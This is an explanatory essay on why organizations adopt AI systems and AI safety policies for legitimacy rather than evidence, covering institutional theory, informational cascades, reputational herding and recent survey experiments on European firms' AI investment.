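# Why organizations adopt AI systems and safety practices for legitimacy rather than evidence

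## What it means to adopt a practice for legitimacy

Organizations often adopt a technology or safety practice because respected peers, professional bodies or public authorities expect it, before anyone knows whether it works. Sociologists call this adoption for legitimacy, and since the 1970s they have studied it in schools, hospitals, city governments and large companies. AI has created two new settings for it. Companies and governments are buying AI systems whose returns they struggle to measure, and the developers of the most capable systems are publishing safety policies against severe harms that are rare or have not happened yet.

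A hypothetical mid-sized insurer uses an AI system to sort claims. Its main competitors have each put an AI policy on their websites, a large client has begun asking for one, and the board wants to know why the company has none. A lawyer reads the competitors' policies and drafts something similar, with a promise to review every AI system once a year, and the board approves it the same month. Nobody at the insurer asks whether the competitors' policies have changed how they handle claims, and the competitors have never checked. The new policy may turn out to be useful, but the board approves it knowing only what competitors have published and what the client wants, with no evidence of its effects.

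The insurer gained legitimacy, which is the judgement of outsiders that an organization's conduct is proper and normal for its kind. Many scholars still quote the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition, in which a legitimate organization's actions seem "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of some social system. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, shortens this to "perceived appropriateness" and leaves out "desirable", a word that invites confusion with status and reputation. A good reputation sets a company apart from its rivals, whereas a company can be legitimate just by resembling them so closely that nobody questions it.

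Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish organizations that outsiders accept without thinking from those that outsiders have examined and found proper. Shoppers take an old food company for granted, while food inspectors regularly check and pass it. The company's standing with the inspectors is less secure. Most uses of AI had neither kind of standing when Larsen (2021) examined them in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*. AI had few standards, rules or certifying bodies, and Larsen argued that a field in that condition can move fast but is more likely to provoke dispute.

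### Myth and ceremony

The theory goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which examined why organizations have formal structure, meaning their departments and posts and the written goals and policies that link them. Followers of Max Weber had argued that formal structure spread because organizations with clear structures were better at coordinating work, which becomes harder as markets and states grow. Yet researchers studying organizations repeatedly found that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to control much. If formal structure does so little to coordinate work, coordination cannot be the whole reason it exists.

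Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations build many of these structures because society regards the structures as the rational way to do things. They called such beliefs myths, though a myth in their sense may be true. People who hold a myth treat a social purpose as a technical matter with correct procedures, and the myth has such wide support that no single organization can simply opt out. People then regard the procedures as legitimate "apart from evaluations of their impact on work outcomes". An organization adopts a procedure ceremonially when it does so to gain that legitimacy.

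In one of their examples, a company writes safety rules and puts up No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, because without them it would face charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, closure by the state. In another, a company hires economists whose analyses nobody may read or believe. The analyses reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

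Conforming in this way gives an organization legitimacy, which brings the loans, customers and grants that keep it alive. Efficiency also helps organizations survive, and Meyer and Rowan never denied this. How much each matters depends on whether outsiders can judge the output. A buyer can inspect a car, but nobody can inspect a high-school graduate in the same way, so a school's survival depends largely on its certified teachers and recognized courses. An AI system that answers customers' calls is more like the car, since its owner can count the problems it resolves. An AI ethics board is more like the school, because it is meant to prevent harm, and neither the company nor its critics can easily count harms that did not happen. If Meyer and Rowan are right, governance and safety practices should be more prone to ceremonial adoption than AI tools with a measurable output.

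Powerful organizations also help create the myths. Meyer and Rowan observed that car makers try to shape the legal standards and public expectations by which people judge cars. An AI developer does something similar when its competitors model their safety policies on its own, whether or not it intends to.

### Three pressures toward sameness

Organizations that conform to the same myths end up looking alike. DiMaggio and Powell gave the standard account of this process, called isomorphism, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000). They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy, and they named three pressures that make organizations in the same field resemble each other.

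Mimetic pressure is the pull organizations feel to copy their peers when they are unsure what to do. For example, a bank might install a customer-service chatbot because two larger banks have one, though neither has released any results.

Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards. Data scientists who learned at university that a responsible team documents its models carry the habit from one employer to the next.

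Coercive pressure comes from law or from partners too powerful to refuse. For example, a ministry might turn away software suppliers that cannot produce an AI risk assessment.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews some four decades of research on this scheme and finds mixed results, with support for each of the three pressures. One elite bank, for instance, copied prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. American employers changed their structures, and later their practice, under employment equity law, although they had a large say in what compliance meant. A 2009 meta-analysis by Heugens and Lander found that all three pressures make organizations more alike.

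Few researchers have measured how alike organizations become. Most tracked the spread of one practice and assumed that the organizations adopting it were growing alike. Where researchers did measure likeness, the result depended on what they measured. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found that British public bodies complied closely with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common form. Kraatz and Zajac found that American college programmes grew less alike as the field matured, because colleges were competing for students. Boxenbaum and Jonsson think the theory that organizations grow alike still needs work before anyone could properly refute it.

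Organizations can also become alike for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. Those with the same technical problem may arrive at the same solution, and competition may remove those that do not. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, argue that companies that leave decisions to AI tools will also become more alike, because the tools learn from pooled data and choose what suits the average user. Their example is predictive text in email. Someone about to write that they hope a colleague is staying safe accepts the suggested stock phrase instead, and so do thousands of others. If insurers all came to handle claims in the same way, the reason might be that they got their AI tools from the same supplier.

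### Early and late adopters

A sharper test is to compare the organizations that adopt a practice early with those that adopt it late. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker devised this test in 1983 to study American civil service reform, which replaced political patronage in public jobs with competitive examinations. They tracked the reform's spread through city governments from 1880 to 1935. Cities adopted it quickly in states that required it by law and slowly in states that left the decision to each city.

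In the states without a mandate, cities' reasons for adopting examinations seemed to change over time. Early on, Tolbert and Zucker could predict which cities would adopt them from local characteristics, such as size and the share of immigrants in the population, because the adopters were the cities with the problem that examinations were meant to solve. In later decades those characteristics predicted little, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then a proper city government was expected to have examinations.

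The same reasoning applies to software that reads medical scans. If hospitals short of radiologists buy it first, and five years later hospitals buy it regardless of staffing, the pattern fits the two-stage account but does not prove it. A practice tends to become cheaper and better understood as it spreads, so a late adopter with a milder need may have good reasons of its own, and the link with local conditions would fade in that case too. A 2009 study by Kennedy and Fiss, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson present as a challenge to Tolbert and Zucker, found that early and late adopters alike expected gains in both efficiency and legitimacy. The division into a practical first wave and a conformist second one is therefore probably too simple.

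### Adopting without doing, and doing without result

Whether an organization carries out a practice after adopting it can also suggest why it adopted it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (2001), followed these programmes over six years. Some companies bought back the shares, but others left their programmes largely unimplemented, more often where top executives had power over the board. In earlier work on long-term pay plans for chief executives, Westphal and Zajac had found that late adopters were less likely than early ones to implement the plans, as one would expect if the late adopters mainly wanted to be seen to have a plan.

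Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. A short delay, such as when a company has not yet trained its staff on a policy it approved last month, does not count. Meyer and Rowan saw decoupling as a natural result of adopting structures for ceremonial reasons. When an organization must adopt a structure that would interfere with its work, it can adopt the structure formally and carry on as before, provided that outsiders take it on trust and do not inspect it closely.

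*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two gaps. In a policy-practice gap, the organization does not carry out the policy it has adopted. For example, an insurer promises to review every AI system once a year but reviews none. In a means-ends gap, the organization carries out the policy but does not get the intended result. The insurer reviews every system on schedule but wrongly refuses as many claims as before.

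Bromley and Powell consider the means-ends gap more common today than the policy-practice gap, and more consequential. Demands for accountability push organizations to bring practice into line with policy, even where it is unclear how the practice relates to the goal. These organizations then monitor and evaluate themselves extensively. Their internal structures grow more complicated, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals. An auditor who confirms that an AI company carried out its reviews has ruled out a policy-practice gap but not a means-ends gap, because the reviews may still not achieve their purpose.

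Boxenbaum and Jonsson list several conditions that make a gap between policy and practice more likely, including strong coercion, distrust of whoever applies it, and doubt that the practice works. Companies are less likely to let such a gap develop when they have close ties to a government that may be watching. The gap doesn't show why an organization adopted a policy. A company can adopt one in good faith and then run out of money to carry it out, and a company that wanted only approval can still carry it out in full.

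### Adopting on evidence

An organization adopts a practice based on evidence when knowledge it already has about the practice's effects influences its decision. That knowledge might come from its own pilot, measured results at a similar organization, a controlled trial, or a test of the mechanism, such as an experiment showing that a filter blocks the requests it should. The number of other adopters is much weaker evidence, because it is informative about effects only if earlier adopters had learned something about them, and later adopters often don't know whether they had.

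If a trial in 2026 shows that a practice works, a company that adopted it in 2024 was lucky or had good instincts, but it did not act on that evidence. Stated reasons are a poor guide to why an organization adopted a practice, because myths in Meyer and Rowan's sense are expressed in technical language. The insurer's directors will cite risk management in the board minutes whether they studied the risk or only looked at competitors' websites. It is more useful to ask what would have changed the decision. On the facts given, the insurer probably would not have written a policy if its peers and its client had been indifferent, and probably would not have dropped the idea if a good study had found no benefit. Many real cases will be mixed, with some knowledge of effects and some wish to look respectable.

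An organization's reason for adopting a practice does not determine whether the practice works. A company that puts up No Smoking signs purely to protect itself in court may still have fewer fires. The insurer's borrowed policy could lead a reviewer to notice that the system mishandles claims from one region. Conversely, a hospital that buys scan-reading software because of a careful trial may find that the software does worse on the hospital's own patients. The hospital's decision can also earn the approval of regulators and other hospitals, so legitimacy may be a by-product of adopting on evidence.

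AI developers' safety policies are a hard case for this standard. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, and commits the developer to test for them and strengthen its safeguards if they appear. Neither Anthropic, which published an early framework in 2023, nor the developers that followed could have tested a framework against a catastrophe. They could gather only indirect evidence about whether the tests detect dangerous capabilities when they are present, whether the safeguards hold up against determined attackers, and how comparable rules have fared in other hazardous industries. A developer that looked into these questions before publishing was adopting its framework on evidence, even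 if the evidence was thin, while one that had read only its competitors' frameworks was in the same position as the insurer.

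## Why an organization copies others when nobody knows what works

A company that adopts a practice because its competitors have may be reasoning well, since the competitors presumably investigated it first and watching them takes almost no effort. But if the competitors reasoned the same way, a long list of adopters may rest on the findings of the first two or three. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain how this happens even when everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in. They define an informational cascade as a run of identical choices in which later choosers ignore their own evidence and follow earlier ones.

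### A cascade step by step

Suppose firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI tool that reads invoices. The tool works for all of them or for none, and at the start the odds are even. Buying costs half of what a working tool is worth, so a firm should buy if it thinks the tool is more likely than not to work. Each firm runs its own small trial, which is right two times in three. It can see what earlier firms decided but not how their trials went, and if it finds the odds exactly even, it tosses a coin.

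| Firm | What it sees | Its own trial | Chance that the tool works | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Good | 67% | Buys |
| First | Nothing | Bad | 33% | Declines |
| Second | One purchase | Good | 80% | Buys |
| Second | One purchase | Bad | 50% | Tosses a coin |
| Third | Two purchases | Good | 83% | Buys |
| Third | Two purchases | Bad | 56% | Buys |

After two purchases, the third firm buys the tool even if its own trial goes badly. It knows that the first buyer had a good trial, and that the second either had a good trial too or had a bad one and decided to buy by coin toss. If the tool works, the chance of two purchases is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 5/9. If it does not work, the chance is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 2/9. Two purchases therefore put the odds that the tool works at 5 to 2. A bad trial halves those odds to 5 to 4, which is still better than even.

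The fourth firm can infer that the third would have bought in any case, so the third purchase gives it no information and it faces the same 5 to 2 odds. So does every firm after it. In the same way, two refusals at the start lead every later firm to refuse. If the first two firms disagree, their choices cancel out and the third firm decides as if it were the first. That happens two times in nine, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten firms is about one in 1,800.

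If each firm's trial is right with probability p, the cascade ends on the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When p is two-thirds, this is 5/7, so the cascade is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 33% for a firm that relied only on its own trial. Even with a thousand firms, the error falls by only about five percentage points, and that reduction comes from the first few decisions. If three firms had shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the cascade.

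A respected first mover can make things worse. If the first firm's trials are slightly more accurate than everyone else's, say right 68% of the time, the second firm will defer to it even after a bad trial of its own, and the cascade begins at once. The whole industry is then right 68% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that firms from the third onward would be better off if the first firm's trials were slightly less accurate than theirs, because the second firm would then act on its own evidence and later firms could learn from its choice.

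A cascade rests on so little evidence that one unfavourable public report can end it, however many firms have already bought. Even a report slightly less reliable than a single firm's trial is enough to make the next firm consult its own results again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the possible example of a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that the new corn tasted worse.

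Regular public evidence helps even more. In a calculation with 1,000 choosers, each with private evidence that was right 75% of the time, the chance of ending in the correct cascade was 81% with no public information. It rose to 86% with an average of one public result and to 98% with an average of ten. By this reasoning, a handful of published trials would help AI buyers more than hundreds of announcements of adoption.

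The example depends on a yes-or-no choice. If firms could buy anything from one licence to ten thousand, the size of each order would reveal how good the buyer's trial had been, and later firms could keep learning from earlier ones. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) consider this objection and a second one, that investors can also learn from market prices. They argue that herds can still form despite both if investors don't have to act in a fixed order. The first objection probably applies more to AI software, which a company can buy by the seat, than to an ethics board or a published safety policy, which a company either has or lacks. Firms also talk to each other, and the results of failed projects leak out, so pure cascades, where nobody learns from anyone else's results, must be rare outside the laboratory.

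### Failing in company

The firms in the example want to make the right choice. Managers at real firms also want to keep their jobs, which gives them another reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is rational for the manager, even though it is wasteful for society.

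In their model, two managers decide in turn on the same kind of investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers receive useful information, while the others receive noise. Employers see both decisions and how the investment turned out, and revise their opinion of each manager. Able managers tend to receive similar information because they "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) put it in *Reputational Herding*, so disagreement in itself counts against the managers. If both invest and both lose, employers can suppose that two able people had the same bad luck. The second manager therefore does better to copy the first and share any blame than to risk being wrong alone.

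Scharfstein and Stein thought that the result required able managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen's (2000) comment *Herd Behavior and Investment* showed that it does not, except in a special case. Suppose an investment has a 55% chance of success but would lose far more if it failed than it would earn if it succeeded. The first manager has favourable information and invests. The second has unfavourable information, which cancels out the first manager's, so the chance of success returns to 55%. The expected return is negative, so an owner would not invest. The second manager invests anyway, because a manager's reputation in the labour market depends on predicting the outcome correctly, and success is still more likely than failure.

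Cascades and reputational herding can therefore occur separately, under conditions that Ottaviani and Sørensen give. A sole owner would still copy others in a cascade. Reputational herding happens because different people make the decision and bear the loss, so owner-run companies should do less of it. Like seeking legitimacy, it involves caring about an audience, but the manager is protecting a career and may harm the organization by doing so.

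A similar problem can arise further down the hierarchy. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) models a manager who wants workers to check a new technology before using it, and who can punish those who don't only by replacing them. Replacing many people at once is expensive, so once the technology is useful to more than a certain share of the staff, the threat of dismissal is no longer credible and the workers skip the checking. Some keep using the technology even after they find out it is flawed. Tenev applies the argument to generative AI, which is useful in so many jobs that a company could hardly dismiss everyone who had trusted a wrong answer. One remedy in the model is a known order of responsibility, such as seniority. The most senior person in any group of shirkers would then expect to be punished first and so would do the checking, which would put the next most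 senior person in the same position.

### Copying success stories

In practice, organizations see what others chose and also hear about the results, mostly from conference talks and the business press, and mostly when the results were good. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulates firms that respond to perceived failure by imitating their most successful peers. The simulation produced realistic waves of adoption even when the innovations were worthless.

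Luck alone can start such a wave. Suppose a retailer has an excellent year because of weather and location, and it also set up an AI innovation team that year. Disappointed rivals look for what the retailer did differently and set up their own teams. A few of these rivals have good years too, which creates more success stories. The rest are disappointed again and copy somebody else. In Strang and Macy's simulation, the cycles were most robust when the innovations had modest benefits, so a fad does not show that the practice is useless.

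Success can also lead firms to adopt a practice. Dion, of the Audencia Nantes School of Management, ran a business game with 578 participants in which firms could spend money on an unexplained "X factor" that had no effect on performance. Players kept paying for it. The most profitable firms did most of the spending, presumably because they could afford to, so an observer would have seen that successful firms tended to invest in the X factor. The same effect could explain surveys that find more AI projects at profitable companies.

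Real managers seem to behave partly as Strang and Macy assumed. *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) examined the accounts of managers on benchmarking teams, whose job was to study other companies' practices. The managers started from a problem, concentrated on performance and drew heavily on success stories. They also paid close attention to prestigious firms, whether or not those were the top performers, and Strang and Still revised the model to account for this. The managers' accounts are consistent both with copying prestigious firms to find what works, if managers take prestige as a sign of competence, and with copying them to gain approval.

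### Four explanations of one adoption curve

When a practice spreads, the number of adopters often follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. According to *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2014), researchers most commonly assume that this curve results from contagion, in which adopters promote the innovation directly to their contacts. In a variant, people imitate their rivals instead. For AI, there are four main possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about who adopts, in what order, and what adopters do when the results disappoint.

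| Explanation | Who adopts first | Who follows | After bad news about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from peers | Firms with strong evidence of their own | Firms that can observe earlier adopters and resemble them | Adoption stalls or reverses, quickly if the evidence was thin |
| Competitive pressure | Firms that gain most from a lead | Direct rivals, soonest where competition is fierce | Firms stay only while they fear that rivals gain from it |
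| Legitimacy | Firms with a practical need, or with demanding audiences | Firms that answer to the same clients, regulators or professions, whatever their need | Firms keep the formal policy while outsiders expect it, and may do less behind it |
| A shared cause, such as a price fall | Firms with the greatest need | Firms with lesser needs, even if they know nothing of each other | Each firm goes by its own results, and a price rise reverses the trend |

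The order in which organizations adopt a practice doesn't distinguish these four explanations well, because those with the greatest need could easily come first under any of them. Some late adopters have little apparent need, like the later cities in Tolbert and Zucker's study, but they may have adopted because the price fell rather than to gain legitimacy.

How organizations respond to bad news about a practice is usually better evidence of why they adopted it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that rests on penalties for deviants, the advantages of using what others use, or a simple wish to conform. Such conformity grows stronger as more people join, but a cascade remains as weak as it was after the first few. Suppose a well-publicized study found that AI ethics boards prevent nothing. If companies dissolved their boards within a year, learning would be the better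 explanation for the boards' spread. If companies kept the boards but had them meet less often, legitimacy would be the better explanation. This test can still mislead, because a company may keep a disappointing AI system after signing a five-year contract or dismissing the staff who used to do the work. It may also have good results of its own that outweigh the study.

Several of these causes usually operate at once, and one can set off another. A fall in price might bring in the first buyers, and others might learn from them, until clients come to expect every organization to have the product. Asking how much each cause contributed at a given time is therefore more useful than asking which one explains a whole industry.

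### Why correlated adoption proves so little

Suppose a researcher finds that law firms are more likely to buy contract-review software when more of the other firms in their city already have it. The firms may be influencing each other, but the same correlation could arise without any firm paying attention to another. The vendor may have opened a sales office in the city, or a large local bank may have asked all its lawyers to work faster. Or the city may attract firms that handle routine contracts, which the software suits.

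It is hard to tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members, because the members' own choices make up the average. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. He separated three reasons why members of a group might act alike. They may respond to each other's actions, respond to each other's characteristics, or share characteristics and circumstances. One firm's adoption causes another's only in the first case. A researcher who established that it did would still not know whether the second firm was learning, competing or seeking approval.

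Knowing who adopted a tool first also doesn't show whether later adopters copied earlier ones. If the tool's price falls steadily, large firms may buy it in March and small ones in September, and the small firms will appear to have copied the large ones even if they bought because the price fell.

To test whether firms copy their peers, a researcher has to change what a firm believes about its peers and nothing else. The cleanest way is to choose at random which firms receive information about their peers. In *Innovation without Borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) told a random half of some 3,300 European firms how many similar firms had invested in AI. Any later difference between the two halves can be attributed to that information, because a fall in price or a new sales office would have affected both.

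Researchers who cannot run an experiment may be able to use a natural one. If a regional grant paid for AI software at some hospitals, a researcher could look at hospitals outside the region that compare themselves with the recipients. A rise in adoption there would suggest that the recipients influenced them, provided that the grant did not affect them in any other way.

Baumann and colleagues point out that a perfect monopolist could still learn from other firms' investments but would have no rival to fear, so a response that grows with the number of competitors suggests competitive pressure. To test for legitimacy, a researcher could tell some firms how many peers have adopted a practice, others how well it worked for those peers, and others that large clients have begun to ask for it. Firms that respond to the results are learning about effects, while those that ignore the results and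 respond to the clients' wishes may be seeking legitimacy, although they may also want to keep a client for commercial reasons. The researcher should then check whether the response is weaker for practices that outsiders cannot see.

### When copying is the sensible choice

Copying can still be reasonable. The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that "uncertainty provides an excellent reason for imitation of observed success", a remark that Posen, Yi and Lee (2019) discuss in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*. In the invoice example, a firm that copies the others is right 71% of the time without running a trial, whereas a firm that relies only on its own trial is right 67% of the time. Once a cascade has begun, a trial of that quality could not change the firm's decision, so even a cheap one would waste money. Copying can also help when the others know no more than the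 copier. Park and Puranam, in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, found in simulations that it corrects for some of the limitations of learning only from one's own experience.

How well copying works depends on whom a firm copies and how similar their situations are. Posen and colleagues simulated benchmarking, in which a firm adopts practices that are common among the leading firms, and compared it with copying some of the practices of the single best firm it can observe. Copying the best firm did better when the same practices suited everyone, because benchmarking selects practices for being common and so spreads some bad ones. Benchmarking did better when practices that suited one group of firms harmed another, because it kept firms closer to the habits of their own group. A small hospital that copies the AI policy of the most admired technology company risks adopting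 practices that don't suit hospitals, and benchmarking would make that less likely.

*Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) also uses a simple simulation to show that imitation works better when firms start out closely matched. The lead then passes from one firm to another, so imitators see a variety of practices. If one firm stays ahead for years, everyone copies the same practices and alternatives get little attention.

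The strongest reservation about copying is its effect on the industry, more than on the individual firm. A company that copies saves the cost of research but adds nothing to what the next company can learn, and if every company copies, nobody finds out whether the practice works. With invoice software the damage is limited, because buyers will notice unpaid bills within weeks and tell others. A practice meant to prevent a rare disaster may go untested for years. During that time a useless safeguard will have the same record as a good one, and companies could go on copying either.

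## Whether companies adopt AI because their rivals do

In late 2025, Baumann and colleagues tested whether news about rivals changes a firm's plans for AI. They added questions to a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, and analysed the answers of 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. More than half of the firms had fewer than 15 employees. A general manager, finance director or similar executive answered for each firm, usually by telephone.

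Interviewers asked executives what share of firms in their own country, sector and size class had invested in AI by June 2025, then asked the same question about Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies. A random half of the executives then heard the actual figures from an earlier round of the survey. Afterward, all the executives estimated how many of these firms would invest in AI in the next twelve months, and said what percentage of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

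Most executives had guessed too low. On average they thought 16% of similar domestic firms had invested in AI, 14 percentage points below the actual figure. Their guesses also varied little with actual investment rates. In Greece 20% of firms had invested and in Austria 48%, yet the average guess in every country was between about 12% and 22%. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, put the average error in the same survey at 18 points, and a plain-language summary by Baumann and colleagues for the European Central Bank puts it above 20. The actual figures were themselves estimates from an average of 56 firms per group, and in one case from three. Errors in those estimates may account for part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain one this large and consistent.

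Firms that were given figures about their rivals planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% among firms that were not. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The increase came mainly from firms that had most underestimated their rivals, as one would expect if the figures caused it.

Executives had made different errors about domestic and foreign firms, so Baumann and colleagues could estimate the effect of each belief separately. Suppose two firms both guess ten points too low about domestic rivals. One hears the true figure and raises its forecast by four points, while the other hears nothing and keeps its forecast. If the first firm then plans to put two points more of its investment into AI than the second, each one-point rise in its forecast increased its planned AI share by half a point. Comparing firms this way across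 errors of every size, they estimated that one more point of expected domestic adoption raised a firm's planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign adoption was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance. The news had raised forecasts by 4.3 points for domestic firms and 3.3 for foreign ones, so the two estimates together imply that it raised the planned AI share by about 1.7 points, close to the 1.8 observed.

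Baumann and colleagues found a clear effect only on how much firms planned to spend on AI. They found no significant effect on whether a firm planned to invest at all, and 78% of the firms that heard nothing already expected to invest something.

### Robots but not AI in Italy

An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict the European one. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used the Bank of Italy's annual survey and covered about 3,000 firms with at least 20 employees. Italian executives underestimated their rivals' adoption even more, by 24.6 points on average. Again a random half learned the actual figure, and the share planning to use robots by 2027 rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans for AI hardly changed. Planned use of predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and planned use of generative AI fell by 0.2, and neither change was significant.

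Cullen and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of no effect. Their margins of error include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, compared with an effect of 6.7 points for robots. They suggest that plans to use AI had less room to increase because about half of the firms already had them. Rivals' use of AI was also mostly experimental, so firms that had fallen behind may have felt less urgency than they would have about robots.

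The wording of the message could also explain the result. Each firm heard a single combined figure for the share of rivals using AI, robots or both, so a manufacturer that heard a high figure may well have pictured robots. The result could then arise even if firms think about the two technologies in the same way.

The two experiments also agree more than their headlines suggest. Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm would use AI at all, and neither study found a significant effect on that. Among firms that have already decided to buy AI, news about rivals seems to increase planned spending on it. There is much less evidence that such news leads other firms to adopt AI.

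Both studies recorded firms' plans, which firms don't always carry out. A working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared American firms' forecasts of their AI use with their actual use six months later. Forecasts made in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of firms using AI would rise by more than a quarter, but it rose by only 14%. Forecasts made at the end of 2025 were close, with over 20% of firms expecting to use AI and just over 21% doing so by the second quarter of 2026. This is mildly reassuring about the European experiment, which took place at the same time as the later forecasts. But it is weak evidence about plans that an executive revised during a telephone call, which firms may abandon sooner than plans they made on their own.

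### Learning, competition or legitimacy

Competition and learning could each explain why firms responded to news about their rivals. Either would make domestic firms matter more than foreign ones, because domestic firms are closer competitors and work under more similar conditions. To separate the two explanations, Baumann and colleagues compared groups of firms that probably face different amounts of competition at home. The table shows how much one more point of expected domestic adoption raised each group's planned AI share.

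| Basis of comparison | Stronger domestic competition | Weaker domestic competition |
|---|---|---|
| Firm size | Smaller firms: 0.84* | Larger firms: 0.43 |
| Market | Less concentrated: 0.80* | More concentrated: 0.42 |
| Sector | Hard to trade across borders: 0.68 | Easy to trade across borders: 0.47* |
| Exports | Low: 0.71* | High: 0.49 |

*Less reliable, because the news gave too little separate variation in beliefs within this group.

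All four comparisons fit the idea that competition matters, but each includes an unreliable estimate. In Italy, the effects for robots were somewhat larger where competition was weaker (in concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins), though these differences could easily be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some role, because firms with little competition responded too.

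Neither study isolates legitimacy as a motive. A firm that wants to look normal to its bank, customers and job applicants would also pay more attention to domestic firms than to foreign ones. The researchers told executives nothing about what clients or lenders expected, so they could not detect that motive. The European message also described the other firms as "potential competitors", which may have encouraged executives to think about rivalry.

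The European results count against one version of the legitimacy argument, in which firms imitate whoever has the most prestige. In every country, executives believed, often wrongly, that firms in Germany, France and Italy invested more in AI than firms in their own country did. News about these supposed leaders didn't change the executives' plans, as it should have if they had wanted to resemble them.

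An executive who has just learned that rivals invest more might also give the interviewer a higher figure to avoid seeming behind the times. The executive would then be seeking legitimacy, but this would change only the answer, not the firm's budget. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because they see no reason why executives would exaggerate about robots but not about AI. In the European study, the gap between domestic and foreign effects also makes exaggeration a less likely explanation.

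A German experiment comes closer to separating the motives. The trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), describes two messages planned for June 2024. One group of firms would read about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another would read how many firms in their industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) followed the firms over time, so it could track actual adoption and not just intentions. Executives became more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Among firms where the respondent had real authority over decisions, those whose respondent had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

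Those firms seem to have acted on what they believed AI would do for them, which is ordinary learning. News of how many competitors used AI led firms that already used it to cut their prices, as firms do when they expect tougher competition. The same news made firms that had not yet adopted AI more optimistic about their business. A manager who worried mainly about looking out of date would have little reason to respond in either way.

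Firms may also want investors' approval. In *Herding Toward AI*, Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used data on employees' skills to measure how closely firms followed their competitors in acquiring AI talent. Following competitors was associated with about $630,000 more in capital investment when the firm also had absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to take in and use outside knowledge. If investors cared only about appearances, that ability should have mattered less. This is only a correlation, however, and firms that attract capital for other reasons can afford both to hire AI specialists and to make use of them.

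### What adopters knew about returns

Copying would matter less if firms also had good evidence of their own. Most of them use AI in some form. Ferrando and colleagues found that about 70% of euro area firms did so in December 2025, counting those that were just experimenting, but only 7% described their use as significant. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used it. A Census Bureau survey produced a much lower American figure of 21%. Such gaps are common because surveys differ in which firms they reach and what they count as use.

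Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity between users and non-users of AI on average, although users in information technology and research were more likely than non-users to report gains.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, then subtracted the change in employees from the change in revenue to get an average productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025. The same executives gave higher figures when they estimated the gain in output per worker directly.

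A more favourable study of over 12,000 European firms found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with the benefits going mostly to medium and large firms, according to pseudolus's summary, *AI Adoption Boosts European Firm Productivity by 4% Without Short-Term Job Losses*. Because productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, the researchers needed a measure of each firm's exposure to AI that did not depend on its own success. They matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate as that measure, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*.

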